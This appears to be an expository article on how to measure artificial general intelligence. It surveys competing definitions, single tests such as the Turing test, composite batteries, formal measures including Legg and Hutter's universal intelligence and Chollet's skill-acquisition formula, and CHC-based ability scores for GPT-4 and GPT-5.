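# Judging general intelligence by several criteria at once: breadth, transfer, novelty, efficiency and reliability

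## What a test of general intelligence has to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A handful of tests reveals a good deal about a person, because somebody who plays chess well can almost certainly also learn to drive and to follow a recipe. The same inference fails for machines, which can be excellent at one task and very bad at a closely related one. Researchers have therefore proposed judging AI systems on several criteria at once, and five recur: breadth, transfer, novelty, efficiency and reliability.

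### The term and its three main definitions

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They had to be able to do work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

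Hardly anyone picked up the phrase from Gubrud. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) date this to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote; Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the single dimension that psychologists extract from people's scores on many different mental tests, but he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general. The book emphasized replacing people less than Gubrud had, and emphasized more the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when a system was built.

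Some definitions of AGI still emphasize replacing people, while others emphasize learning new things. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A more recent statement by its chief executive, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not define it. The Charter's definition is narrower than what many people once meant by AGI. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) describes how the meaning narrowed from any task a person can do, including fixing a car, to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those.

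The best-known statement of the learning side is Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his ARC-AGI puzzle tests, turns this into a threshold in *ARC-AGI Series*, where it defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence because developers can give a system skill at any given job with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

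Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a third definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They require an AGI to be at least as versatile and as skilled at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. They divide these capabilities into ten abilities taken from the study of human intelligence, leave out physical skills, and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

These definitions can give different results for the same system. A system trained on huge archives of each office job in turn might outperform the staff at most of those jobs but need another archive for every further job. It could satisfy the Charter's definition but would fail Chollet's test. A system that learned as fast as a person would pass that test even if it had been taught nothing, though it would not meet the Charter's definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones,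 2026) applies several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under those based on human mental tests or skill acquisition, and the economic definitions could not be applied without data on whether the systems were replacing labour. More evidence about capabilities will not resolve such disagreements, since the definitions measure different quantities.

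### Tests that captured one thing

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the oldest of the single tests. A judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Machines now pass it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants spent five minutes conversing with a human and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. They picked GPT-4o, a baseline, 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A sound measure of intelligence would not rate those two systems about equal. An earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), suggests why this test does. Style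 and social or emotional cues influenced the verdicts more than anything traditionally counted as intelligence. In that experiment, real people convinced their judges only 67% of the time.

Chess proved to be a poor test of general intelligence, because a machine could win without having any. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with tree search and hand-built knowledge, and could do nothing but play chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had listed what the game demands of human players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and it seemed to follow that a machine would need all of these to win. Chollet argues that this was a mistake because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it, whereas the general ability behind Deep Blue's play belonged to its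 engineers. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire skills over a broad range.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that one task, predicting the next word of a text, demands so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. He may be right about how language models acquired that range, but a single test would still not be enough, because checking it requires trying many different tasks.

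*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes two more practical proposals. The coffee test goes back to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The test requires coping with a kitchen the robot has never seen, but a robot with only household skills could pass, while a system that proves theorems but has no arms would fail. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. This test is far broader, but it measures only output. A collection of programs, each built for one occupation, might pass even if none of them could learn a related one. It is also unclear what counts as doing a job. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often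 transforms a whole process instead of taking over what people did in it.

### An early composite: the I-athlon

By the mid-2010s, many researchers wanted to replace the Turing test with a set of tests. About fifty of them, from roboticists to psychologists, met in Austin in 2015 to discuss the idea, according to Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test Bring On the Turing Decathlon*. Three IBM researchers, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), then proposed one of the more detailed plans in *I-athlon*.

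Their model was the Olympic decathlon, where athletes often win on total score despite losing individual events to specialists. They described twenty-one candidate events, including planning, translation, common-sense physics, collaboration, and control of a body in a virtual environment. Software would score the answers and generate fresh test items from a numerical seed, so that other laboratories could reproduce a test exactly. Every event would use the same five performance levels. Crowdsourced human contestants would set levels one to four, and level five would be some fixed factor above the best human level. In the planning event, a contestant would stack blocks to reach a given height while the software varied their size and number, or added wind and earthquakes. Using fewer blocks and fewer attempts would earn extra points. In the body-control event, sensors might be added or disabled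 halfway through.

Adams and colleagues wanted each event to exercise a small number of abilities together, because they saw that if each event tested only one, somebody could bundle narrow programs behind a switch that selects the right one for the event. This probably would not have been enough, since a developer who knows the events can build a program for each combination too. Chollet objected similarly to benchmarks that generate new levels of a video game, because anyone who has the generator can produce unlimited practice material. In 2019 he also listed the I-athlon among several ambitious test suites that nobody had put into practice. Its designers wanted a standard formula for the total score but left it unresolved. They accepted that events differ in "intelligence value" and expected agreement on the weights to be difficult.

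### Five criteria, and systems that split them

The I-athlon's events mix several qualities that later work tends to separate. The five criteria used here synthesize several such proposals and are not an agreed standard. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Other lists would be defensible. Burnell and colleagues, for example, also want to measure response speed and a system's behavioural tendencies, such as its appetite for risk.

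Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can do, or abilities it has, at a given level. For example, a hotel caretaker has breadth if they can mend a tap, calm an angry guest and balance the petty cash.

Transfer is how much learning or experience on one task improves performance on another. For example, someone who speaks Spanish picks up Italian faster than someone who speaks only English. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, uses transfer to distinguish AGI from narrow AI. Measuring transfer requires comparing learners who have the earlier experience with learners who don't.

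The novelty criterion measures how well a system performs on tasks that neither it nor its developers could have prepared for. A comparable task for a cook would be using an ingredient that she has never seen and her teachers never mentioned. The definition includes developers because otherwise a program could look inventive merely because its programmer worked out the answer in advance.

Efficiency is how little experience, action, computation or money a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner driver who passes the test after twenty lessons has learned more efficiently than one who passes it after eighty.

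Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or its conditions change slightly. For example, a reliable bus service runs on time on most days, and also when it rains.

Breadth, transfer, novelty, efficiency and reliability are separate criteria because systems often do well on some and badly on others. A pocket calculator is almost perfectly reliable but has next to no breadth. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. GPT-5 was broad and could use what a user taught it within a conversation, but it retained none of this afterwards, so it couldn't transfer what it had learned to tasks in later conversations.

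A system can also be broad without being able to handle novelty. Chollet imagines a very large lookup table that stores video game situations, each with a suitable action, and responds to any new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, it can master the game. Adding tables for more games, even a hundred, would increase the system's breadth, but it still couldn't play a game it had no table for. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet likewise distinguishes training for a wide range of tasks from facing any new task and solving it independently.

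A system can cope with novelty and still be inefficient. OpenAI's o3 did much better than earlier systems on the unfamiliar grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, but Science News reported that it cost about $30 per puzzle in an economical setting and about $3,000 in a less economical one.

A system can learn efficiently and still be unreliable. Suppose it picks up any office procedure from two demonstrations but then gets each step wrong one time in five. If a job has ten steps, all must succeed, and the errors are independent, the system finishes the job correctly with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. High peak skill doesn't guarantee reliability either. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

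### Terms of measurement

A *profile* lists a system's score on each criterion or ability. A *composite score* weights those scores and combines them into one number. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a profile of ten ability scores and weight them equally to get a composite of 57%, which doesn't show that one of the ten scores was zero.

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine. The choice of group greatly affects the standard the machine has to meet. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine. University graduates or paid online volunteers would set a different standard.

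A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Tests made for people often lack it when given to AI systems because, as Davis notes, their designers assume that whoever takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. For example, a history quiz is a fair test of a student's memory, but if an AI system is allowed to search the internet during the quiz, its score reflects its ability to search.

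That example involves the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. The harness can affect a score by more than the gap between rival models. GPT-6 Astra is the OpenAI model whose release prompted claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. It scored 62.7% on the interactive test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to the AGI Society. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%.

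## Formal definitions that combine several criteria

The I-athlon's designers left open how much each event should count towards the total. By then, theorists had spent almost a decade on definitions that settle such questions with an equation. To write one, they have to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, and whether to count the resources a system uses to learn them. Anyone can then work out the consequences of those decisions, and some are far from what one would want of a measure of intelligence.

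### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of this definition mathematically. Legg had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, had earlier described AIXI, a theoretically ideal learning agent.

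An agent, in their sense, is anything that exchanges signals with its surroundings, such as a program, an animal or a person. In each round it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then chooses an action. The reward replaces a verbal explanation of the goal, as treats do when a trainer teaches a dog. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one head every time. A good player who notices that the coins are biased will start guessing differently.

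The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ is its score, and μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate, an infinite set that includes the coin game, chess and every maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, because otherwise many agents would collect infinite reward in the long run and nobody could tell them apart.

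K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each additional bit of complexity halves it. An environment of complexity 5 has a weight of 1/32 and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, so the simpler one counts 32 times as much. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in the simpler environment and nothing in the more complex one adds about 0.031 to its score, while an agent that does the reverse adds about 0.001.

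Some such weighting is necessary, because equal weights over infinitely many environments are mathematically impossible. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Since 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple hypotheses as part of intelligence, and they want a measure that rewards it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does seem to have a gap, because the razor is advice about what to believe, and it isn't obvious that it should also determine how much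 an environment counts in a score.

The formula nevertheless ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which is complex enough to have a small weight. A basic learner that records which actions earned reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. It still fails in a game that gives reward only when the player alternates between "up" and "down", since it does not remember its own last action. An agent with a longer memory masters that game and scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. AIXI, which no computer can run, ranks highest. It weighs up every computable environment that fits its experience so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

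Legg and Hutter's scale combines breadth and learning in one quantity without contradiction, but they could not say where a human would fall on it. They suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specializes in processing input from the human senses.

### Which criteria the formula covers

Universal intelligence accounts for breadth because it sums over every computable environment. It also accounts for adaptation, because the agent has to discover each environment's rules for itself. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way, so the measure also reflects how efficiently the agent uses data.

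Legg and Hutter's formula deliberately leaves out computational efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person merely because its brain is smaller. They accept that an absurdly large table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked across enough environments. Chollet, by contrast, uses a lookup table of video game moves as an example of skill without intelligence. Allowing such tables also means that the formula covers novelty only partly. The agent starts with no experience in each environment, but its developers may have prepared it for as many environments as they like.

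The formula does not measure reliability, because V is an expected value. An agent that earns 0.5 on every attempt has the same V as a less reliable one that earns 1 on half of its attempts and nothing on the rest. The formula does not measure transfer between environments either. It scores each environment separately, starting from an empty history, so nothing that an agent learns in one can help it in the next.

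### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A description of chess takes a few bits in a programming language with a built-in command for the game, and many more in most other languages. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore defined relative to a particular reference machine. Mathematicians usually treat this as a minor problem, because a translation program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so the complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant. In universal intelligence, however, complexity appears in the exponent of each environment's weight, so if a change of machine makes an environment 10 bits simpler, its weight goes up by a factor of 1,024.

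Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort scores. In one possible environment, the agent's first action fixes all its later rewards, with one action leading to the maximum reward for ever and another to zero for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that happens to start with the lucky action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the unlucky one scores below 0.001, whatever it can do afterwards. AIXI itself scores close to the bottom if its first action is the unlucky one.

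Their more general construction works for any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. With enough weight on that environment, an agent that follows the rule scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the rule is to do nothing. For agents with a limited lifetime, they also found machines on which all possible agents get the same score. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective", which is the most damaging result about a definition that Hutter also co-wrote.

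Agreeing on weights therefore remains a problem, as it was for the I-athlon's designers. Legg and Hutter had hoped that weights from the theory of computation would be free of the cultural choices behind ordinary intelligence tests, but somebody still has to choose the machine that determines the weights, and few readers are likely to notice that choice.

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would use such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, and they suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they found the order of their simple example agents fairly stable under natural choices of machine.

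Nobody has managed to define "natural". One attempt was to find a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily each can simulate the others, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept a machine only if short programs translate between it and some standard machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

Their figures also suggest that the rule would accept some bad machines. One such machine is so biased towards one rule of behaviour that AIXI would abandon that behaviour only if it expected less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Running ordinary programs on this machine takes about 10 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed to translate in the opposite direction depends partly on the length of the favoured rule, which can be very short, as with "do nothing". The defence shows that the worst cases are contrived,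 but it does not identify one correct ranking.

The proofs cover every possible agent, including ones that nobody will ever build, so no experiment could have established these results. That generality also means the proofs don't provide a score for any existing AI system. The formula doesn't either, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general.

### The anytime test

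Legg and Hutter thought their definition could still be useful despite this. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and in practice they test sequences for a finite number of regularities. Intelligence might be tested similarly, with a sample of environments in place of the infinite sum. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test. They noted that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning a calculation can get ever closer to the true value but never reach it.

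Sampling environments is difficult because the simplest ones have most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the sixteen or so environments of complexity 4 or less would have about 95% of it. A sample drawn with those weights would consist mostly of trivial environments, and a genius who was careless with simple things would do badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in the rest determines almost the entire score. Many of the simple environments also don't distinguish between agents, for instance because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

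Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made several repairs. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version that adds the length of the environment's program and the logarithm of its longest response time, so that a computer can calculate it once the number of rounds is fixed. They kept only environments in which the agent's actions can still affect its reward at every point. They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and balanced each environment so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero.

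The test adapts to the agent taking it. It begins at complexity level 1 and allows the agent one microsecond. The testing program picks an environment of the current level that the agent has not met before, lets the agent act until the time is up, and records its average reward. The program then multiplies the level by that reward and adds half the result to the level. At level 4, an average reward of 0.5 raises the level to 5, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 3. The time allowance grows by half after every environment, whatever the result. Its designers call it an "anytime" test because it can be stopped at any moment. The score is the average reward over all the environments so far.

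Because the time allowance grows, the same test can measure very fast and very slow agents. If the allowance starts at one microsecond, it reaches one second after about 34 environments, which together last about two seconds. A person would earn nothing until then and could then begin to play. The rule for changing levels deters agents from cheating by failing narrowly, dropping to an easier level and collecting high rewards there. Because the level falls in proportion to the loss, an agent can return to the easy environments only through heavy losses, which count toward its average.

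In one sample environment, the agent moves around a grid of nine by nine cells whose opposite edges are joined. Two objects, Good and Evil, follow fixed paths, and the agent earns more the closer it is to Good and the further it is from Evil. In a simple version, Good always steps left and Evil always steps right. An agent can earn nearly the maximum reward by wandering until its reward exceeds 0.5, which happens only when it is in the same cell as Good, and then stepping left every time. More elaborate versions add obstacles and more moving objects.

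Hernández-Orallo and Dowe present this as the first general and feasible intelligence test. It includes speed in the score and gives complex environments more influence than universal intelligence does. But the results they list for a random agent, a human and a superintelligent agent are illustrative, not measured, and they left open how long a person would need for a good assessment. Scores still depend on the reference machine, although less so in a longer test. Besides the choice of machine, which Leike and Hutter criticized, making the definition practical required choosing the starting level, the rate at which time grows and the family of environments.

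### Counting resources, knowledge and experience

The AI researcher Pei Wang includes resource limits in his definition of intelligence, which *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) quotes as "adaptation to the environment using limited resources". On this view, a system is more general if it can adapt to a wider class of environments within realistic limits. Legg and Hutter objected to such definitions. They argued that if limits on computation are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them, and that if somebody found a way around them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The first part of this argument is weak when the aim is to compare systems, because all real systems have limits, but some reach the same result with a tiny fraction of the computation that others need.

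Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to meet several of the five criteria at once, working on unanswered questions (novelty), carrying methods from one problem to another (transfer), and making do with a limited number of experiments (efficiency). Measuring this would require deciding which discoveries count and how much data, money and human help the system may use.

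Bennett sorts the strategies for making systems more intelligent by what they maximize. Builders of large language models have mostly maximized resources, while AIXI is an example of searching for the simplest form. Bennett's own principle is to keep the constraints on what a system does as weak as possible, by preferring the rule that excludes the least among those that fit the evidence. This can conflict with Occam's razor. "Visit only on Mondays" is a shorter rule than "visit on any day except when the family is abroad", but it excludes far more. If Bennett is right, the preference for simplicity that determines every weight in universal intelligence is at best a proxy for something else.

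Chollet is concerned with a different kind of resource, the information that a system had to work with. His formula divides what a system achieves by its priors, meaning what it knew before it began to learn, and its experience, meaning what it took in while learning. Each task in a stated scope contributes roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, each further weighted by the value of skill at that task. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors needed to acquire them. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is near 0 if the simplest solution to the practice cases also solves the test cases, and near 1 if that solution barely helps with them.

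Suppose two systems learn to sort an unfamiliar kind of invoice and both reach 90% accuracy, but the fast learner needs 3 examples and the slow learner needs 3 million. For a crude calculation, assume that both have priors worth 1 unit, that each example counts as 1 unit of experience, and that the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The fast learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 3), or about 0.11. The slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 3,000,000), or about 0.00000015. The two tie on final accuracy, but the fast learner's score is about 750,000 times higher.

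The full formula would change that factor. Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner, so 3 million nearly identical invoices amount to far less than 3 million units. But so many examples probably include something close to every test case, which lowers the generalization difficulty for the slow learner and widens the gap again. Priors count in the same way as experience. If the fast learner's developer had written detailed rules for these invoices into it beforehand, raising its priors from 1 unit to 42, its score would drop from 0.11 to 0.01.

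Chollet's formula covers efficiency and novelty far better than universal intelligence does, and it covers breadth through the scope. It covers reliability only if the definition of skill includes it. Some people also doubt that the formula captures the whole of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker finds it hard to deny that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to that alone. Legg and Hutter had raised the related question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. Chollet's formula would tend to favour the child, whereas a test of present ability would favour the adult.

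Chollet defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks instead of looking for a universal measure. He holds that for general AI, the scope and the assumed starting knowledge should be human. Others may disagree with that choice, but it is easier to see than the assumptions in a reference machine. Like universal intelligence, his formula cannot be calculated exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Outsiders also rarely know what a commercial model has learned from. With his ARC-AGI puzzles, Chollet tries to limit priors and experience instead of calculating them.

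### Separating capability from generality

All the formulas so far produce an average, which can hide whether a system is evenly competent or very good at some tasks and very poor at others. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and co-workers defined separate measures of capability and generality. They order tasks by difficulty and plot the share that a system solves at each level. Capability, or how much the system can do, is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how close the curve comes to a step, where the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

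They measure the departure from a clean step as the spread. Its square is the capability multiplied by the difference between twice the average difficulty of the solved tasks and the capability. For a clean step, the average difficulty of the solved tasks is exactly half the capability, so the spread is zero. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, and a normalized version runs from −1 to 1. Here are three imaginary systems on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10:

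| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Normalized generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

These systems would have the same average score. System B might be a specialist that solves every number puzzle and no word puzzles. A system that solves all of the easiest tasks and nothing else gets the top score for generality, so high generality alone is not a great achievement. To support a claim of human-level AI, a system would need high scores on both measures.

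Unlike universal intelligence, these quantities are easy to calculate from real results. The researchers applied them to 48 people and 12 simple programs that had to continue letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and missed easy ones that followed another pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and normalized generality had a correlation of only 0.03, so one barely predicts the other. On one set of simple interactive environments, machines were more general than people.

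Results like these depend on how researchers measure difficulty. For the letter series, they used a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity that accounts for running time. They also compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. They measured the difficulty of each flower in two ways, by the share of its ten nearest neighbours that belong to another species and by the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify it. Different programs ranked as the most general under the two measures. The choice of difficulty scale therefore affects the result much as the choice of reference machine does in universal intelligence, although it is easier to try several scales and compare the results. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen, since a program can be perfectly general over letter series and unable to do anything else.

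## Breadth: test batteries modelled on human abilities

Measuring a system's generality requires choosing a set of tasks. Psychologists faced the same choice when they built intelligence tests for people, and they have spent more than a century finding out which mental abilities correlate and which vary independently. Two recent batteries (sets of tests taken together) use that work to measure the breadth of AI systems. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety adapted an established theory of human abilities, while a Google DeepMind team drew up its own list of abilities from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

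### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human mental abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, each of which divides into narrow abilities. Narrow abilities include induction, associative memory (linking things that had no previous connection) and spatial scanning (finding a path through a complicated picture).

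The map of human abilities comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of test scores that rise and fall together across people. Suppose a thousand people take twenty tests. Those who are good at recognizing a shape after it has been turned also tend to be good at seeing which flat pattern folds into a cube, but both scores are worse at predicting how many digits a person can repeat. An analyst would infer one ability behind the two shape tests and another behind the digit test. Psychologists have repeated this with many collections of tests, and Carroll reanalysed several hundred data sets in his 1993 survey.

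Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and say that almost all the major intelligence tests clinicians give to individuals have moved towards it since the late 1990s. Their co-author Kevin McGrew has done much to develop the theory, so they are not neutral judges, but they refer readers to published criticism of it.

CHC has two practical advantages for testing AI. Its list of abilities is based on data, whereas the I-athlon's designers had to choose their twenty-one events by judgement. It also has decades of test items that psychologists designed to isolate one ability at a time. Isolation is useful because a system can often get through a complicated task by using a strong ability to make up for a weak one.

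### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues turned CHC's broad abilities into ten headings worth 10 percentage points each. A system that earns all 100 would meet their definition of AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
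| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying six bags of nine | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
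| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten abilities are divided into parts, many of which have a pass mark. Science, for example, is worth 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. A system earns one point for the top grade in the Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, in physics, chemistry or biology. It earns both points for the top grade in two of these subjects. A third adds nothing, because the aim is to check for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every science. Common sense is also worth 2 points, with no partial credit.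 The system must exceed 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and 80% on a set about everyday morality, with internet search switched off, although search is allowed for current affairs.

A person does the grading by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their definition is a collection of task descriptions with examples, not a dataset or an automatic evaluation, and that anyone can apply it using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good score on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Developers sometimes train on questions that closely resemble the test, so a grader should also reword the questions or try similar ones.

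This makes the battery harder to game than a fixed dataset, but its results are also harder to reproduce. Some task descriptions are more precise than others, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores. The I-athlon's automatic scoring would have avoided this disagreement. The published scores also have no margins of error, so a difference of a point or two between systems probably means little.

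### Where GPT-5 gained and where it did not

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech, but none for hearing rhymes, keeping a rhythm or judging music. It got half the marks for interpreting images and most of the marks for generating them. It scored zero for spatial scanning and for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes.

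Another 17 points come from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes), but only half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The example of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards just from being told whether each choice was right. Adaptation counts for only one point in a hundred, although it is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

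Long-term memory barely changed between the two models. Both could fluently produce ideas and names learned in training, but both got zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One test question is what key strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought there. Both models also got zero for every part of memory storage, including remembering a story, a grocery list or a user's preferences from an earlier day.

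Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for GPT-6 Astra or other 2026 models, so the 57% score may not describe current systems. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Some of the gaps they found persisted into 2026. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described a new test of spatial reasoning about stacked blocks on which people scored roughly 94% to 97%. Every model that could read images scored below about 45%, while guessing would give 25%. The human figure comes from only 16 people, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference.

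### Capability contortions

Someone who used GPT-5 to work on a long document in 2025 might have thought it had long-term memory, which it lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute such impressions to "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a very weak one and makes the system look more general than it is.

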